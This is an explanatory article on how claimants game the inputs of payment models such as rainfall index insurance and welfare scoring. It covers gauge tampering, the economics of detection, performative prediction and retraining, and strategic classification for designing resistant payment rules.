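# Gaming the inputs of models that decide payments: theory, field evidence and safeguards

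## How a payment rule gives people a reason to change its inputs

Many payments depend on a formula or a statistical model. Drought insurance pays farmers when a rain gauge records too little rain. A welfare office scores households on what they own and sends money to those with low scores. Some private health plans collect more public money for patients whose records list more diseases. These methods cost less than judging every case individually, but those who gain from a payment can sometimes change the data that determines it.

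An input is any reading, record, photograph or declaration that the model uses to compute its output. A claimant is a person or organisation that receives more money when the output moves in a certain direction, and the payout rule converts the output into a sum of money. Gaming means changing an input in order to change the payment, without changing the condition that the input stands for. For example, a farmer who puts a lid on a rain gauge lowers the recorded rainfall without making the field any drier. The damage can outlast the payment, because the organisation running the model will often refit it to data that the model's own use has already altered. Computer scientists study this effect as performative prediction.

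Index insurance for crops is a simple example of the mechanism. It pays on a measured proxy, such as rainfall or average area yield, rather than on the policyholder's own assessed loss. In India, more than nine million farmers held index policies based on weather under a government scheme in the 2010–11 agricultural year, according to *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India* (Clarke, Mahul and colleagues, 2012).

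### One payment, from the gauge to the money

For the 2004 monsoon season the insurer ICICI Lombard sold a rainfall policy that split the season into three phases of crop growth. For the first phase, 10 June to 14 July, the contract set a "strike" of 75 mm, an "exit" of 20 mm and a maximum payment of ₹3,000. The strike is the trigger, the value of the output at which payment begins. If the weather station named in the contract recorded 75 mm or more over the phase, the farmer got nothing. Below that the payment rose in a straight line until it reached the full ₹3,000 at 20 mm. With R for the recorded total in millimetres, and R between 20 and 75:

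payment = ₹3,000 × (75 − R) / 55

Each missing millimetre was therefore worth about ₹55, and a recorded total of 60 mm paid ₹818. The later phases had smaller maximum payouts spread over longer ranges, so a missing millimetre was worth about ₹29 during flowering and ₹15 during ripening. A claimant who could interfere only once would have the most reason to do it in June.

The model here simply adds up rainfall readings. Other contracts use more complex models, but the inputs still determine the payment. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) treats the design of an index as a prediction problem, in which the designer estimates an unobserved loss from the available variables. *Monopoly Pricing of Weather Index Insurance* (2025) describes work that uses neural networks to learn the payout function from many weather indices at once.

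A claimant can influence that route at several points. Some policies insure by the acre, so overstating the acreage at enrolment increases any later payout. The gauge stands outdoors, where people can tamper with it, and an observer who reads it by hand can write down a different number. Altering old weather or yield records can also help a claimant, because insurers use them to set prices and often triggers. The claimant cannot change the payout rule once both sides have signed, but anyone can read it and work out how much money a millimetre on the gauge is worth.

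A small change in recorded rainfall sometimes changes the payment a great deal. Another Indian product paid on the longest run of days with less than 2.5 mm of rain. It paid ₹750 for 17 to 24 days, ₹1,500 for 25 to 29 and ₹2,000 for 30 or more. If a single 3 mm shower falls on day 15 of a 30-day drought, the longest dry run is 15 days and the farmer gets nothing. If the farmer keeps that shower out of the gauge, the recorded run is 30 days and the policy pays ₹2,000. Hiding the same 3 mm under the ICICI Lombard policy would bring in ₹164.

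### What index insurance was supposed to fix

An insurer that pays on each farm's own losses has to inspect each farm, which is expensive where farms are small. It also faces moral hazard, meaning that policyholders take less care, or cause real damage, because a loss is insured. Index insurance was attractive because it seemed to solve both problems. The World Bank's 2011 guide *Weather Index Insurance for Agriculture* says it reduces moral hazard because farmers have "no ability or incentive to influence the claim". One page later, the guide calls for weather stations that record automatically and are secure enough to prevent tampering, and warns that doubts about a station's integrity affect the premium.

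Both passages are reasonable if one distinguishes the weather from the record of it. Farmers cannot influence the weather, but they may be able to influence the record. Clarke and colleagues call station readings "manipulation-resistant", yet they mention in a footnote reports that insured farmers had put ice cubes around the temperature sensors of automatic stations to trigger payments for cold.

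Index insurance comes in three main forms, which expose different inputs to manipulation. Weather-station policies, like the one above, rely on an instrument at a fixed place. Area-yield policies pay when the average yield of a district or village falls below a set percentage of its historical average. They cover every cause of a bad harvest, including pests, but someone has to measure the average, usually through crop-cutting experiments, in which a team harvests and weighs small sample plots. Whoever picks the plot and reads the scale can therefore influence the input. Satellite policies pay according to a measurement taken from orbit, commonly a vegetation index that measures how much sunlight plants absorb. Insurers in Spain and North America have used one for pasture. Farmers cannot tamper with the satellite, but these policies may still use data collected on the ground. For example,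 IGC's *Can index based insurance reduce the vulnerability of farmers to weather?* recommends satellite imagery for insuring tea and keeps weather stations for calibration and testing.

### Basis risk, and why a closer input is easier to influence

Paying on a proxy creates basis risk, the risk that the index differs from the policyholder's real loss, so that a payment is missing or undeserved. This risk can be severe. Clarke and colleagues calculated what all 270 weather products sold in one Indian state in one year would have paid between 1999 and 2007. When a subdistrict's average yield fell to zero, farmers there would still have had about a one-in-three chance of receiving nothing. When yields were twice the historical average, the products would have paid something 45% of the time.

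The yields in those figures came from crop-cutting experiments that had also decided payments under an older scheme, and the researchers suspected that people had under-reported some of them to trigger claims. A falsely low yield would make the weather index look less accurate than it was, so gaming may account for part of the measured basis risk at the low-yield end.

Distance causes some of the mismatch. IGC reports that weather stations less than 4 km apart predict only about 75% of each other's rainfall variability. Farmers seem to know this. J-PAL's *Make It Rain* (2016), a bulletin on ten randomised trials, describes one in Uttar Pradesh where researchers varied the location of the stations. Demand fell 6.4% for each extra kilometre farmers believed lay between them and the gauge. But even at the station itself, rainfall is a loose proxy for plant growth. *Satellite based conditional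 audit index insurance* (2017) cites correlations of 0.26 to 0.70 between the two.

Stigler and Lobell (2021), in *Optimal index insurance and basis risk decomposition*, separate zonal risk from design risk. For each field they take the share of the year-to-year variation in yield that an index fails to explain, 1 − R², and average it over the insurance zone. Zonal risk is the part that remains under the best possible single index, because fields within the zone differ. Design risk is the part added by the index actually in use. They applied this to satellite estimates of maize yields on 159,600 plots in Kenya over four seasons. With the ward as the zone (97 km² on average), the best possible index explained 52% of the variation, the ward's average yield 51%, and simple weather and vegetation indices about 11%. Shrinking the zone helped little, since the best index for a whole county, an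 area 25 times larger, still explained 48%. Four seasons is a short record, errors in the satellite yields probably make the weather indices look worse than they are, and better-designed indices would do better. Still, the wide gap between 51% and 11% favours measuring harvests.

Farmers also control their harvests. The central trade-off in index design is that inputs closer to the farmer's own field track losses better but are easier for the farmer to influence. Elabed, Bellemare and colleagues describe an example from Mali in a 2014 brief for the Index Insurance Innovation Initiative (I4). They had drafted a policy for cotton growers that paid on average yields across a group of about ten village cooperatives. The cooperatives' leaders objected that one village could have a terrible year while the group's average looked normal, and asked for a village-level index. The researchers replied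 that no insurer was likely to offer one, because a cooperative has only 20 to 30 members, many of them related, who could agree to under-report the harvest, neglect the crop or sell the fertiliser.

The compromise was a policy with two triggers. The insurer would pay a village only if its own yield fell below, say, 750 kg per hectare and the average for the wider group was also below 900 kg. The researchers calculated that, at the same premium, the chance that a village with low yields would go unpaid dropped from 45% under the group-only policy to 7%.

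The second trigger protects the insurer by confining gaming to bad years. Suppose ten villages of equal size each average 1,000 kg. If one village reports only half its harvest, the group average falls to 950 kg and the village collects nothing. But in a year when real losses have already pulled the group average below 900 kg, the second condition is met and a village can gain by under-reporting its own harvest. There is no good evidence on whether the design deterred anyone from gaming in Mali, where 16 of 58 cooperatives bought the policy in 2011 and a military coup in March 2012 cut the project short.

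Some insurers have partly returned to checking losses. *When Indemnity Insurance Fails* (2025) notes that the flood insurer FloodFlash requires its American customers, but not its British ones, to prove some damage before it pays. An American customer who wets a flood sensor in a dry building would therefore also have to show damage to be paid.

Pressure to use inputs measured closer to the farm is unlikely to ease. The University of Maryland's *index insurance and basis risk reconsideration* reports that development agencies have funded pilots with more than a million contracts, but few of these pilots grew into lasting markets, and economists attribute much of this failure to basis risk.

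### Five responses to a payout rule

Claimants who want a larger payment can make a false declaration, which the model uses as if it were true. For example, they can overstate the acres they farm or understate their assets or harvest. They can also tamper with a measuring instrument or its data, as farmers in Colorado did with rain gauges that supplied data to a federal insurance programme.

A subtler way to influence a payment is to choose what to submit, or when. A farmer whose insurer bases payments on photographs can photograph the worst corner of the field, or wait until the crop looks its worst. Because the pictures are genuine, a check for forgeries won't detect this selection.

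Claimants can also distort the historical baseline. Area-yield insurance in India pays when yields fall below a threshold computed from past yields, so a false report in one year changes the cover in later years. If an area averages 2,000 kg per hectare over five years and the threshold is 70% of that, the threshold is 1,400 kg. Under-reporting this year's harvest by 500 kg lowers the five-year average by 100 kg and the threshold by 70 kg for as long as the false year stays in the window. This reduces later payments, which mildly discourages under-reporting. Over-reporting in a good year has no such drawback, because no payment is at stake that year and the threshold rises. Clarke and colleagues found limited evidence of over-reporting in the Indian yield data.

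The fifth response, changing real behaviour, is not gaming because the input still records the truth. Much of it is harmless or even welcome. In the three trials summarised by J-PAL that measured farming decisions, insured farmers moved towards crops that were more sensitive to weather and more profitable on average, which does not change the odds of a dry reading at the gauge. Other changes are less welcome. In *The behavioral effects of index insurance in fisheries*, Grimes, Costello and Plantinga (2026) split moral hazard into "chasing the trigger", where policyholders act to make a payout likelier, and "risk reduction", where they take different risks because they have cover. In their simulations of three Norwegian fisheries, policies that protect against poor fish stocks raised harvests by 6% to 20% without anyone tampering with an instrument. They argue that index insurance removes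 trigger-chasing completely because fishers cannot change the temperature of the sea, but this reasoning does not apply to a gauge that a claimant can cover.

Moral hazard in the usual sense belongs with these real changes. In the Malian example, villagers who let the cotton fail have really lost it, unlike those who game the rule by under-reporting their harvest. Adverse selection is different from both. It occurs when higher-risk people or plots enrol more often than lower-risk ones, which can happen without anyone altering data. Under India's older area-yield scheme, farmers with bank loans had to enrol and received ₹3 in claims for each rupee of premium they paid, while farmers who could choose whether to enrol received ₹6.40. Insurers can select too. Clarke and colleagues cite reports that some insurers shortened the sales window where forecasts pointed to payouts and lengthened it elsewhere.

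### When gaming pays

Let G be the extra payment from gaming, c the cost of bringing it about, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. Assume that a claimant who is caught also loses the extra payment. Then the claimant keeps G with probability 1 − p, pays F with probability p and bears c either way, so gaming pays on average when

G(1 − p) > c + pF

or, solving for p, when the chance of detection is below (G − c)/(G + F).

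The condition leaves out a good deal. Many people would not tamper with a gauge for any amount of money, and cautious people would want better than an even bet. The farmer also has to guess G when deciding. Covering the gauge in June gains nothing if so much rain falls afterwards that the total passes 75 mm anyway, or so little that the policy would have paid in full. The condition is more useful for seeing whether a rule change strengthens or weakens the incentive to tamper than for predicting what any one farmer will do.

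If 60 mm of rain falls during the first phase of the ICICI Lombard policy, but someone covers the gauge during a few storms so that it records 30 mm, the payment on each policy rises from ₹818 to ₹2,455, a gain of ₹1,636. Suppose, with invented numbers, that covering the gauge costs ₹5,000, the penalty is ₹50,000 and the chance of detection is 10%. A farmer with one policy then expects to gain ₹1,473 but lose ₹10,000 in costs and penalties, so tampering isn't worthwhile. But the cost of covering the gauge is fixed, while the gain grows with every policy the claimant holds.

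| Chance of detection | Policies needed before tampering pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 30% | 18 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 90% | 306 |

Because the penalty in this example is fixed, even near-certain detection stops deterring tampering once enough money depends on one instrument. Suppose instead that the penalty grows with the gain, so that F = kG. The condition for profitable tampering becomes G(1 − p − pk) > c, and the left side is zero or negative once p reaches 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of three times the gain, a one-in-four chance of detection makes tampering unprofitable at any scale, provided the claimant can pay the penalty.

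One person's tampering also brings money to the neighbours, because the insurer uses the same reading to pay every policyholder in the area. If 500 policies depend on the gauge and the tamperer holds seven, the insurer overpays by about ₹818,000, of which the tamperer collects about ₹11,500. The rest goes to people who did nothing and have no financial reason to report what they saw. A claimant acting alone gains on only seven policies, and so will leave alone many gauges that the village as a whole would profit from covering. If the village acts together, G is the full ₹818,000, the lid and the fine cost the same as before, and tampering is profitable even at a 90% chance of detection. But a larger group will find it harder to keep the secret, so p should rise with the size of the group.

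Claims don't reveal who tampered with a rain gauge, because everyone insured on that gauge is paid at the same rate. An investigator has to look for marks on the instrument, or check whether other gauges recorded rain on the same day. More gauges would help, because less insured money would depend on each one, so there would be less to gain from covering it. But rainfall is patchy, and gauges a few kilometres apart often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them. This patchiness leaves some farmers unpaid and also gives a tamperer an innocent explanation for a dry reading.

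## What happens when a model is retrained on data that people have gamed

Organisations usually refit their models as new data come in. An insurer adds last season's rainfall and yields to its records, and a welfare office re-estimates its scoring formula from a new household survey. If claimants gamed the old model, the data they distorted change the new one. Claimants then react to the new model, which shifts the next batch of data again.

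Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this loop its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when using it changes the data to which the model is later applied. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In that example the prediction changes the outcome, whereas gaming changes the inputs. The framework includes gaming as a special case, which computer scientists study under the name strategic classification.

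### The distribution map

In ordinary machine learning, an analyst has data points z, each made up of inputs x and an outcome y, from a fixed distribution D. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one data point, and the analyst looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed D with D(θ), the distribution of data that results once a model with parameters θ is in use. They call D(·) the distribution map. The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

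PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing it alters both the predictions and the data. The organisation normally doesn't know the distribution map, so it has to deploy a model and wait to find out what data that model produces.

For a simple example, suppose an agency compensates people for a loss. Call the true loss η, measured from its average and scaled to have variance 1. The agency can't observe η when it pays, so it pays θ for each unit of a recorded loss x. Claimants differ in gaming ability g, which covers skill, opportunity and willingness to cheat. It has variance k and is independent of η. Each claimant shifts the record by θg, so

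x = η + θg

When θ is zero, the record doesn't affect the payment and nobody alters it. As θ rises, people shift the record further. Self-interested claimants behave this way if a shift of size b costs them b²/(2g), because the extra payment θb minus that cost is greatest at b = θg. The example measures g as a deviation from its average, because the agency can subtract an average shift from everyone's record, so only the differences between people do damage.

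The agency's average squared error has two parts:

PR(θ) = average of (η − θx)² = (1 − θ)² + kθ⁴

The term (1 − θ)² comes from paying too little for real losses, and kθ⁴ comes from paying for gaming.

### What retraining does

Retraining means choosing the θ that minimises the average loss on the data the previous model produced. In the example, after each round the agency learns the true losses of a sample of claimants and regresses them on the record. The new weight is the covariance of x and η (1) divided by the variance of x (1 + kθ²), so retraining turns a weight of θ into 1/(1 + kθ²).

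Let k = 1, so that people vary as much in gaming ability as in their true losses. Nobody gamed the record before payments depended on it, and the best weight was 1. If the agency uses that weight to set payments, its error is 1.00, the same as if it ignored the record and paid everyone the average amount. The first refit cuts the weight to 0.50. People then game less and the record becomes more reliable, so the second refit raises the weight to 0.80. The next three refits give weights of 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weights converge to about 0.68.

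At that weight, refitting changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable: it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, once people's reactions count. In the example the two weights solve slightly different equations:

stable: kθ³ + θ = 1

optimal: 2kθ³ + θ = 1

For k = 1, the optimal weight is about 0.59. The error is about 0.32 at the stable weight and 0.29 at the optimum, so retraining removes 96% of the error that the best weight would remove. The third refit gives a weight of 0.61, close to the optimum, but the fourth moves it to 0.73, where the error is 0.36. Each refit treats people's current behaviour as fixed, so the agency cannot tell when it has reached a good weight.

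In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) class gaming as an "adversarial" feedback loop that mainly affects the inputs. Their example is a patient who exaggerates symptoms at discharge to be scored as high-risk and receive follow-up care. Changing the inputs alone is enough to change what they mean. In the worked example, the best weight on the record falls from 1 to 0.50 as soon as people start to game it, even though nobody's true loss changes.

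An organisation can check stability fairly easily by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does better. Optimality is harder to check because the organisation generally can't tell from current data how people would behave under a different model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make this point in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, and compare stable models to echo chambers. An agency using a weight of 0.68 would pass the stability check every year, even though a lower weight would reduce both gaming and error.

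The agency could find the optimum directly if it knew how people react. Suppose it deploys a weight of 0.5 and finds that the record has a variance of 1.25. The extra 0.25 is kθ², so k = 1 and the agency can calculate the optimal weight, 0.59. Without a formula for people's reactions, it would have to search by deploying different models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe some methods that search in small steps and others that explore more widely. Small steps can end at a poor model, because the performative risk may have several low points even when the ordinary loss has only one.

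### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some amount, the distributions they produce may differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between distributions is measured by the "earth mover's" distance, the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. In the worked example, changing the weight by 0.1 shifts each record by 0.1 × g, so ε is the average absolute value of g.

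The other two symbols, β and γ, describe the loss function. The analyst uses the slope of the loss with respect to θ to decide which way to adjust the model, and β limits how fast that slope can change when a data point or a parameter changes. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss in θ. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on both sides of its minimum, so the best model changes little when the data change.

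If one refit changes the model by Δ, the data move by at most εΔ, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεΔ. Since the loss has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεΔ/γ. Each change in the model is therefore at most εβ/γ times the one before, and if that ratio is below 1, the changes shrink toward zero. With a ratio of one half, ten refits bring the model more than a thousand times closer to the stable one.

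Retraining may not converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is linear in θ, so γ is zero, and retraining makes θ alternate between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly people react. But the conditions can be stricter than a particular problem needs. In their simulation of credit scoring, loan applicants adjusted three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the reactions were weak but did not converge when they were strong. A slower method, which adjusted the model slightly in each round, also converged when reactions were weak, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for its convergence.

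The theorem doesn't cover the worked example either. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that squared error doesn't have the required curvature at every data point. For a claimant whose record is zero, the error is the same whatever the weight. A direct calculation still shows that, close to the stable weight θ, each refit multiplies the remaining gap by −2(1 − θ). For k = 1 that factor is about −0.64, so the weight overshoots each time but by less and less. The gap shrinks as long as θ is above one half, which is the case when k is below 4.

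Above k = 4 the agency eventually alternates between two weights on the record, which add up to 1 and multiply to 1/k. At k = 9 they are about 0.87 and 0.13. In a year with the high weight, people game heavily and the error is 5.2. The agency responds by switching to the low weight, gaming nearly stops, and the error falls to 0.76. When the agency retrains on the clean data from that year, it returns to the high weight. Its error averages 3.0 over the cycle, three times what it would be if the agency paid everyone the same. The optimum, a constant weight of 1/3, has an error of 0.56.

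At k = 9 there is a stable weight of about 0.40, but refitting to only the latest year's data never reaches it. If the agency refits to all the years together, the weight converges to that value. Starting from 1, it drops to 0.10 after the first refit and then climbs gradually, reaching 0.38 by the tenth. Pooling old and new data is therefore an easy way to prevent large swings, but it also makes the agency slower to respond to real changes, such as a new crop variety or a drier climate.

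Perdomo and colleagues also showed that a stable model can't be very far from an optimal one when people react weakly:

distance between stable and optimal parameters ≤ 2Lε/γ

L limits how fast the loss itself can change as a data point moves. The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, which supports retraining as a safeguard where gaming is mild, but it becomes uninformative where gaming is strong. For example, if a weight must lie between 0 and 1, a bound greater than 1 rules nothing out.

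### Why the best fit trusts gamed data too much

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use the same economic model to compare an organisation that keeps refitting its decision rule with one that can commit to a rule in advance. Their main result is that the committed organisation should give manipulable data less weight than the stable model does, and less than a regression on its own current data would give it.

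The error has two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain even if the agency made the best use of the record, because gaming has blurred it. Misallocation is the extra error from using the record in any other way. At the stable weight misallocation is zero, and lowering the weight slightly adds almost none. The lower weight also reduces gaming straight away, which makes the record more informative, so the first small reduction always lowers the total error. For k = 1, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts information loss from 0.32 to 0.26 and adds only 0.03 of misallocation.

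Keeping the lower weight of 0.59 takes discipline, because a higher one will look better in the data. An analyst who examines data produced under 0.59 will find that a weight of 0.74 fits best and would appear to cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26. If the agency adopts 0.74, people game more and the error rises to 0.37. Testing the new weight on held-out data wouldn't reveal the problem, because people produced those data under the old weight too.

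The agency can build the discipline into retraining by adding a penalty for large weights. If it minimises squared error plus λθ², each refit gives 1/(1 + λ + kθ²). With k = 1 and λ = 0.35, retraining settles at the optimum of 0.59. With k = 9 and λ = 1, it settles at 1/3 and the alternation disappears. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a model from fitting noise, and set their size by testing on held-out data. Here, that method would give almost no penalty if the sample were large, so the agency has to choose λ from an estimate of how much people game instead.

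The gain from commitment depends on how gaming relates to true loss. When gaming ability is independent of true loss, as in the example, the optimal weight is never less than about 79% of the stable one. The gain can be much larger if people with small real losses are the most inclined to game. Frankel and Kartik describe an extreme case in which the stable rule is barely better than ignoring the data, while the optimal rule is almost perfect. Such a correlation can even push the optimal weight above 1, because gaming makes the recorded differences between people smaller than the real ones, and a higher weight corrects for this.

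A government that runs its own benefit programme can announce a rule and keep it, but not every organisation can. Frankel and Kartik argue that in a competitive market, such as bank lending, a firm that deliberately underused its data would lose out to rivals, so the market would tend towards the stable rule. By that reasoning, competing private insurers would find it harder than a public scheme to give gamed records less weight.

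When a model has several inputs, the same logic implies giving more weight to those that are hard to change. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history, and less to current use of credit, if the history is harder to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a model built on this idea in a field experiment in Kenya. All these results concern linear rules. Frankel and Kartik say in slides from 2020 that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but that linear ones are easier to verify and commit to.

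### Triggers and abrupt reactions

The theorem requires that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Payment rules often break that condition. Because covering a rain gauge has a fixed cost, a farmer may leave it uncovered while the reward is small and cover it completely once the reward passes some level.

Suppose nobody games the agency's record when its weight is below 0.5, because gaming isn't worth its fixed cost. At 0.5 or above everyone games, and the resulting shifts in the record have a variance of 3. If the agency starts with a low weight, its data are clean and the best fit is 1. At 1 everyone games, so the next fit falls to 0.25. At 0.25 nobody games, so the fit returns to 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, and no weight is stable. The best policy is a weight just under 0.5, with an error of 0.25, but no regression would produce it. Perdomo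 and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

Abrupt reactions also occur in the real world. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which offered extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The share who graduated jumped at the cutoff. In a later paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call the usual smoothness conditions "patently false in practice". Even when reactions are smooth, a stable model can be impractical to find if they are strong. Finding one is then "PPAD-hard", and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems, which include computing a Nash equilibrium.

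Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the organisation choose at random among several models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produced. They prove that, however people react, an organisation can reach a stable mixture with any standard learning method whose average performance catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Refitting to all past data is one such method if the loss function meets certain conditions.

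A stable outcome of this kind can still be poor. In the fixed-cost example, if an agency refitted its model to all its past data, the weight would end up hovering around 0.5 and would be at or above 0.5 about a third of the time. This mixture of weights is stable because no single weight would have done better on the pooled data. Its average error is 0.50, twice that of an agency that kept its weight just below the point where gaming starts.

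Finding a stable mixture also takes time, because the organisation has to deploy each candidate and see how people respond. For a model with d parameters and a tolerance of δ, the method in Farina and Perdomo's later paper needs roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments, whereas earlier methods needed a number that grew as a power of 1/δ. They also proved that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. The improvement is useful for a website that updates its model every few weeks, but a crop insurer with ten parameters would probably still need tens of deployments, which would take years at one or two growing seasons a year.

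The proofs for randomising assume that people respond to the particular model drawn, as the Wisconsin students responded to the prediction made about them. But a farmer who has to decide before the draw whether to tamper would respond to the odds of each model being drawn. Randomising payments could also mean that two farmers with identical records receive different amounts, which an insurer would find hard to write into a contract or defend to a regulator.

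### What the organisation has to measure

Every refit in the worked example uses the true losses of some claimants, and the theory assumes that the organisation can get them. In the credit simulation, applicants changed their features but could not change the record of who defaulted, which Perdomo and colleagues describe as the convention in this literature. This assumption is reasonable for loans, because a bank knows whether it has been repaid. But a welfare office rarely learns what a household really owns, and a crop insurer may learn about harvests from people who gain when the reported harvest is low.

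If claimants can shift the measured outcome as well as the input, retraining stops working as a safeguard. Suppose they shift both by the same amount, θg. The recorded loss then matches the "true" loss in the agency's files, so the regression gives a weight of 1 and a perfect fit. For k = 1 the real error is 1.00, as bad as ignoring the record. The model is performatively stable, and the agency would find no errors when it tested the model against its own files. Some people may have under-reported Indian crop-cutting yields to trigger claims. If they did, an insurer that trained a model on those yields would have the same problem.

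The remedy is to have someone with no stake in the payments measure the outcome. A random sample of claimants would be enough to estimate a few weights, so this need not be too expensive. But the people in the sample have to behave like everyone else, and they may not game their records if they know in advance that an inspector will visit. The agency would then find that the records were reliable, return to a weight of 1, and pay for heavy gaming among everyone it hadn't inspected.

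Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this gap between a sample and a population mathematically. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts while the rest of the population does the opposite. They derive limits on how wrong the model can be in that case, and these limits rise as more people react. In their example, which uses German administrative records on job seekers, the more people an employment office assigns to training based on its predictions, the less reliably it can learn about the population from the results. A small insurance pilot has the same weakness, because farmers may ignore a gauge when it determines a few payments but tamper with it once it determines thousands.

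The basic framework also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Real claimants learn tricks from their neighbours and remember them. False readings also stay in the data, for example in the averages used to set India's threshold yields. Lowering a weight in a payment scheme may therefore not bring gaming back down to where it was when the weight was last that low. Researchers have extended the theory to cases where the data depend on past models, and Farina and Perdomo show that their results on mixtures also hold in those cases.

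An organisation may not know that its model is causing the change. A run of low rainfall readings, for example, could mean tampering or drought. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment to tell the two apart. For some cases, the organisation replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and later swaps the pattern round. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it receives the favourable prediction, the predictions are probably influencing the data.

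In simulations with 100,000 cases, the method usually detected strong effects and raised false alarms between 0% and 20% of the time. It worked less well when the effect was weak or when only a small share of cases followed the arbitrary pattern. This limits its use for payments, because an insurer could hardly pay a large share of its customers according to an arbitrary pattern, and a season's readings from a few hundred gauges are a small sample. Varying the weight a little between districts would be more acceptable but would reveal less.

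### Accurate payments and fair payments

The performative optimum minimises average squared error, which treats an underpayment to an honest person and an overpayment to a cheat as equally bad. The table shows what two claimants would receive, relative to the average payment, in the worked example with k = 1. The honest claimant has a true loss of 2 and average gaming ability (g = 0). The gaming claimant has an average loss and a gaming ability of 2.

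| Weight on the record | Average error | Honest claimant, true loss 2 | Gaming claimant, true loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (naive) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.68 (stable) | 0.32 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| 0.59 (optimal) | 0.29 | 1.18 | 0.70 |

Under the naive rule, the honest claimant is paid in full and the dishonest one gets the same amount. Moving from the stable weight to the optimum cuts the undeserved payment by 25%, but also cuts the deserved one by 14%. An agency whose main duty is to protect people with severe losses might reasonably prefer the stable weight, or an even higher one, and accept more gaming.

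Honest people also lose money when others game their records. The example leaves this out by measuring g from its average, but in practice the agency has to subtract the average shift from every payment to stay within its budget. If the average gaming ability is 1 and the weight is 0.59, the agency deducts 0.35 from everyone, including people who never altered their records. Payments remain accurate on average only because underpayments to those people offset overpayments to the rest.

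A model can also become more accurate by changing people so that they are easier to predict, without measuring losses any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means predicting people better as they are. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds shift towards whatever the model predicts. The optimal model makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, because extreme predictions make the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. An insurer that judged its model only by prediction error could likewise lower that error by pushing farmers towards crops with predictable losses, even if those crops did not suit them.

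Lastly, gaming ability may contain information the agency cares about. Frankel and Kartik note that g can stand for how much a person values a higher payment, and that their result reverses if the organisation cares enough about g. If the target in the worked example is changed to a weighted average of η and g, the best weight exceeds the stable one once g makes up more than about 38% of the target. In welfare, a family that hides a cow from the assessor may do so because it needs the money more than its neighbours do. Reducing the weight on declared assets would then make payments less responsive to that need.

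## What theory says about triggers, payment schedules and audits

Besides giving a record less weight, an organisation can limit gaming by moving the trigger, making the payment rise more gradually, paying less than the full claim or checking some of the claims. All of these can save money, but they often leave honest people worse off too.

### Moving the trigger

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school could in theory use the number of books at home to choose among applicants. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can buy hundreds that nobody will read. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) use this example in *Strategic Classification* to introduce a game between a designer and the people being judged. The designer publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and each person then changes their inputs if acceptance is worth more to them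 than the change costs. The designer knows these costs and picks the rule that will sort people most accurately by their original inputs once everyone has reacted.

Suppose a drought contract pays ₹1,000 to any farmer whose gauge records less than 100 mm of rain. Each farmer has a separate gauge, and keeping rain out of it costs ₹50 per millimetre. Farmers will then hide up to 20 mm, so everyone with less than 120 mm gets paid. The designer's best response is to lower the trigger to 80 mm. Farmers with between 80 and 100 mm will hide enough rain to get paid, but those with more than 100 mm would have to spend more than ₹1,000 to do so. The contract therefore pays exactly the farmers who had less than 100 mm of rain, as the designer intended.

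With one input, finding the new trigger takes only simple arithmetic. With many inputs, the difficulty depends on what it costs people to change them. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for cases where each set of inputs has a price and moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the extra books. A person can reach any two sets with the same price at the same cost, so the designer gains nothing by treating those sets differently and only has to choose a cut-off price. The method takes a sample of people whose correct classification the designer knows, works out how they would react to each possible cut-off, and chooses the one that produces the fewest errors.

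For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve, is also intractable in the worst case. A rough answer may still be good enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged its cost.

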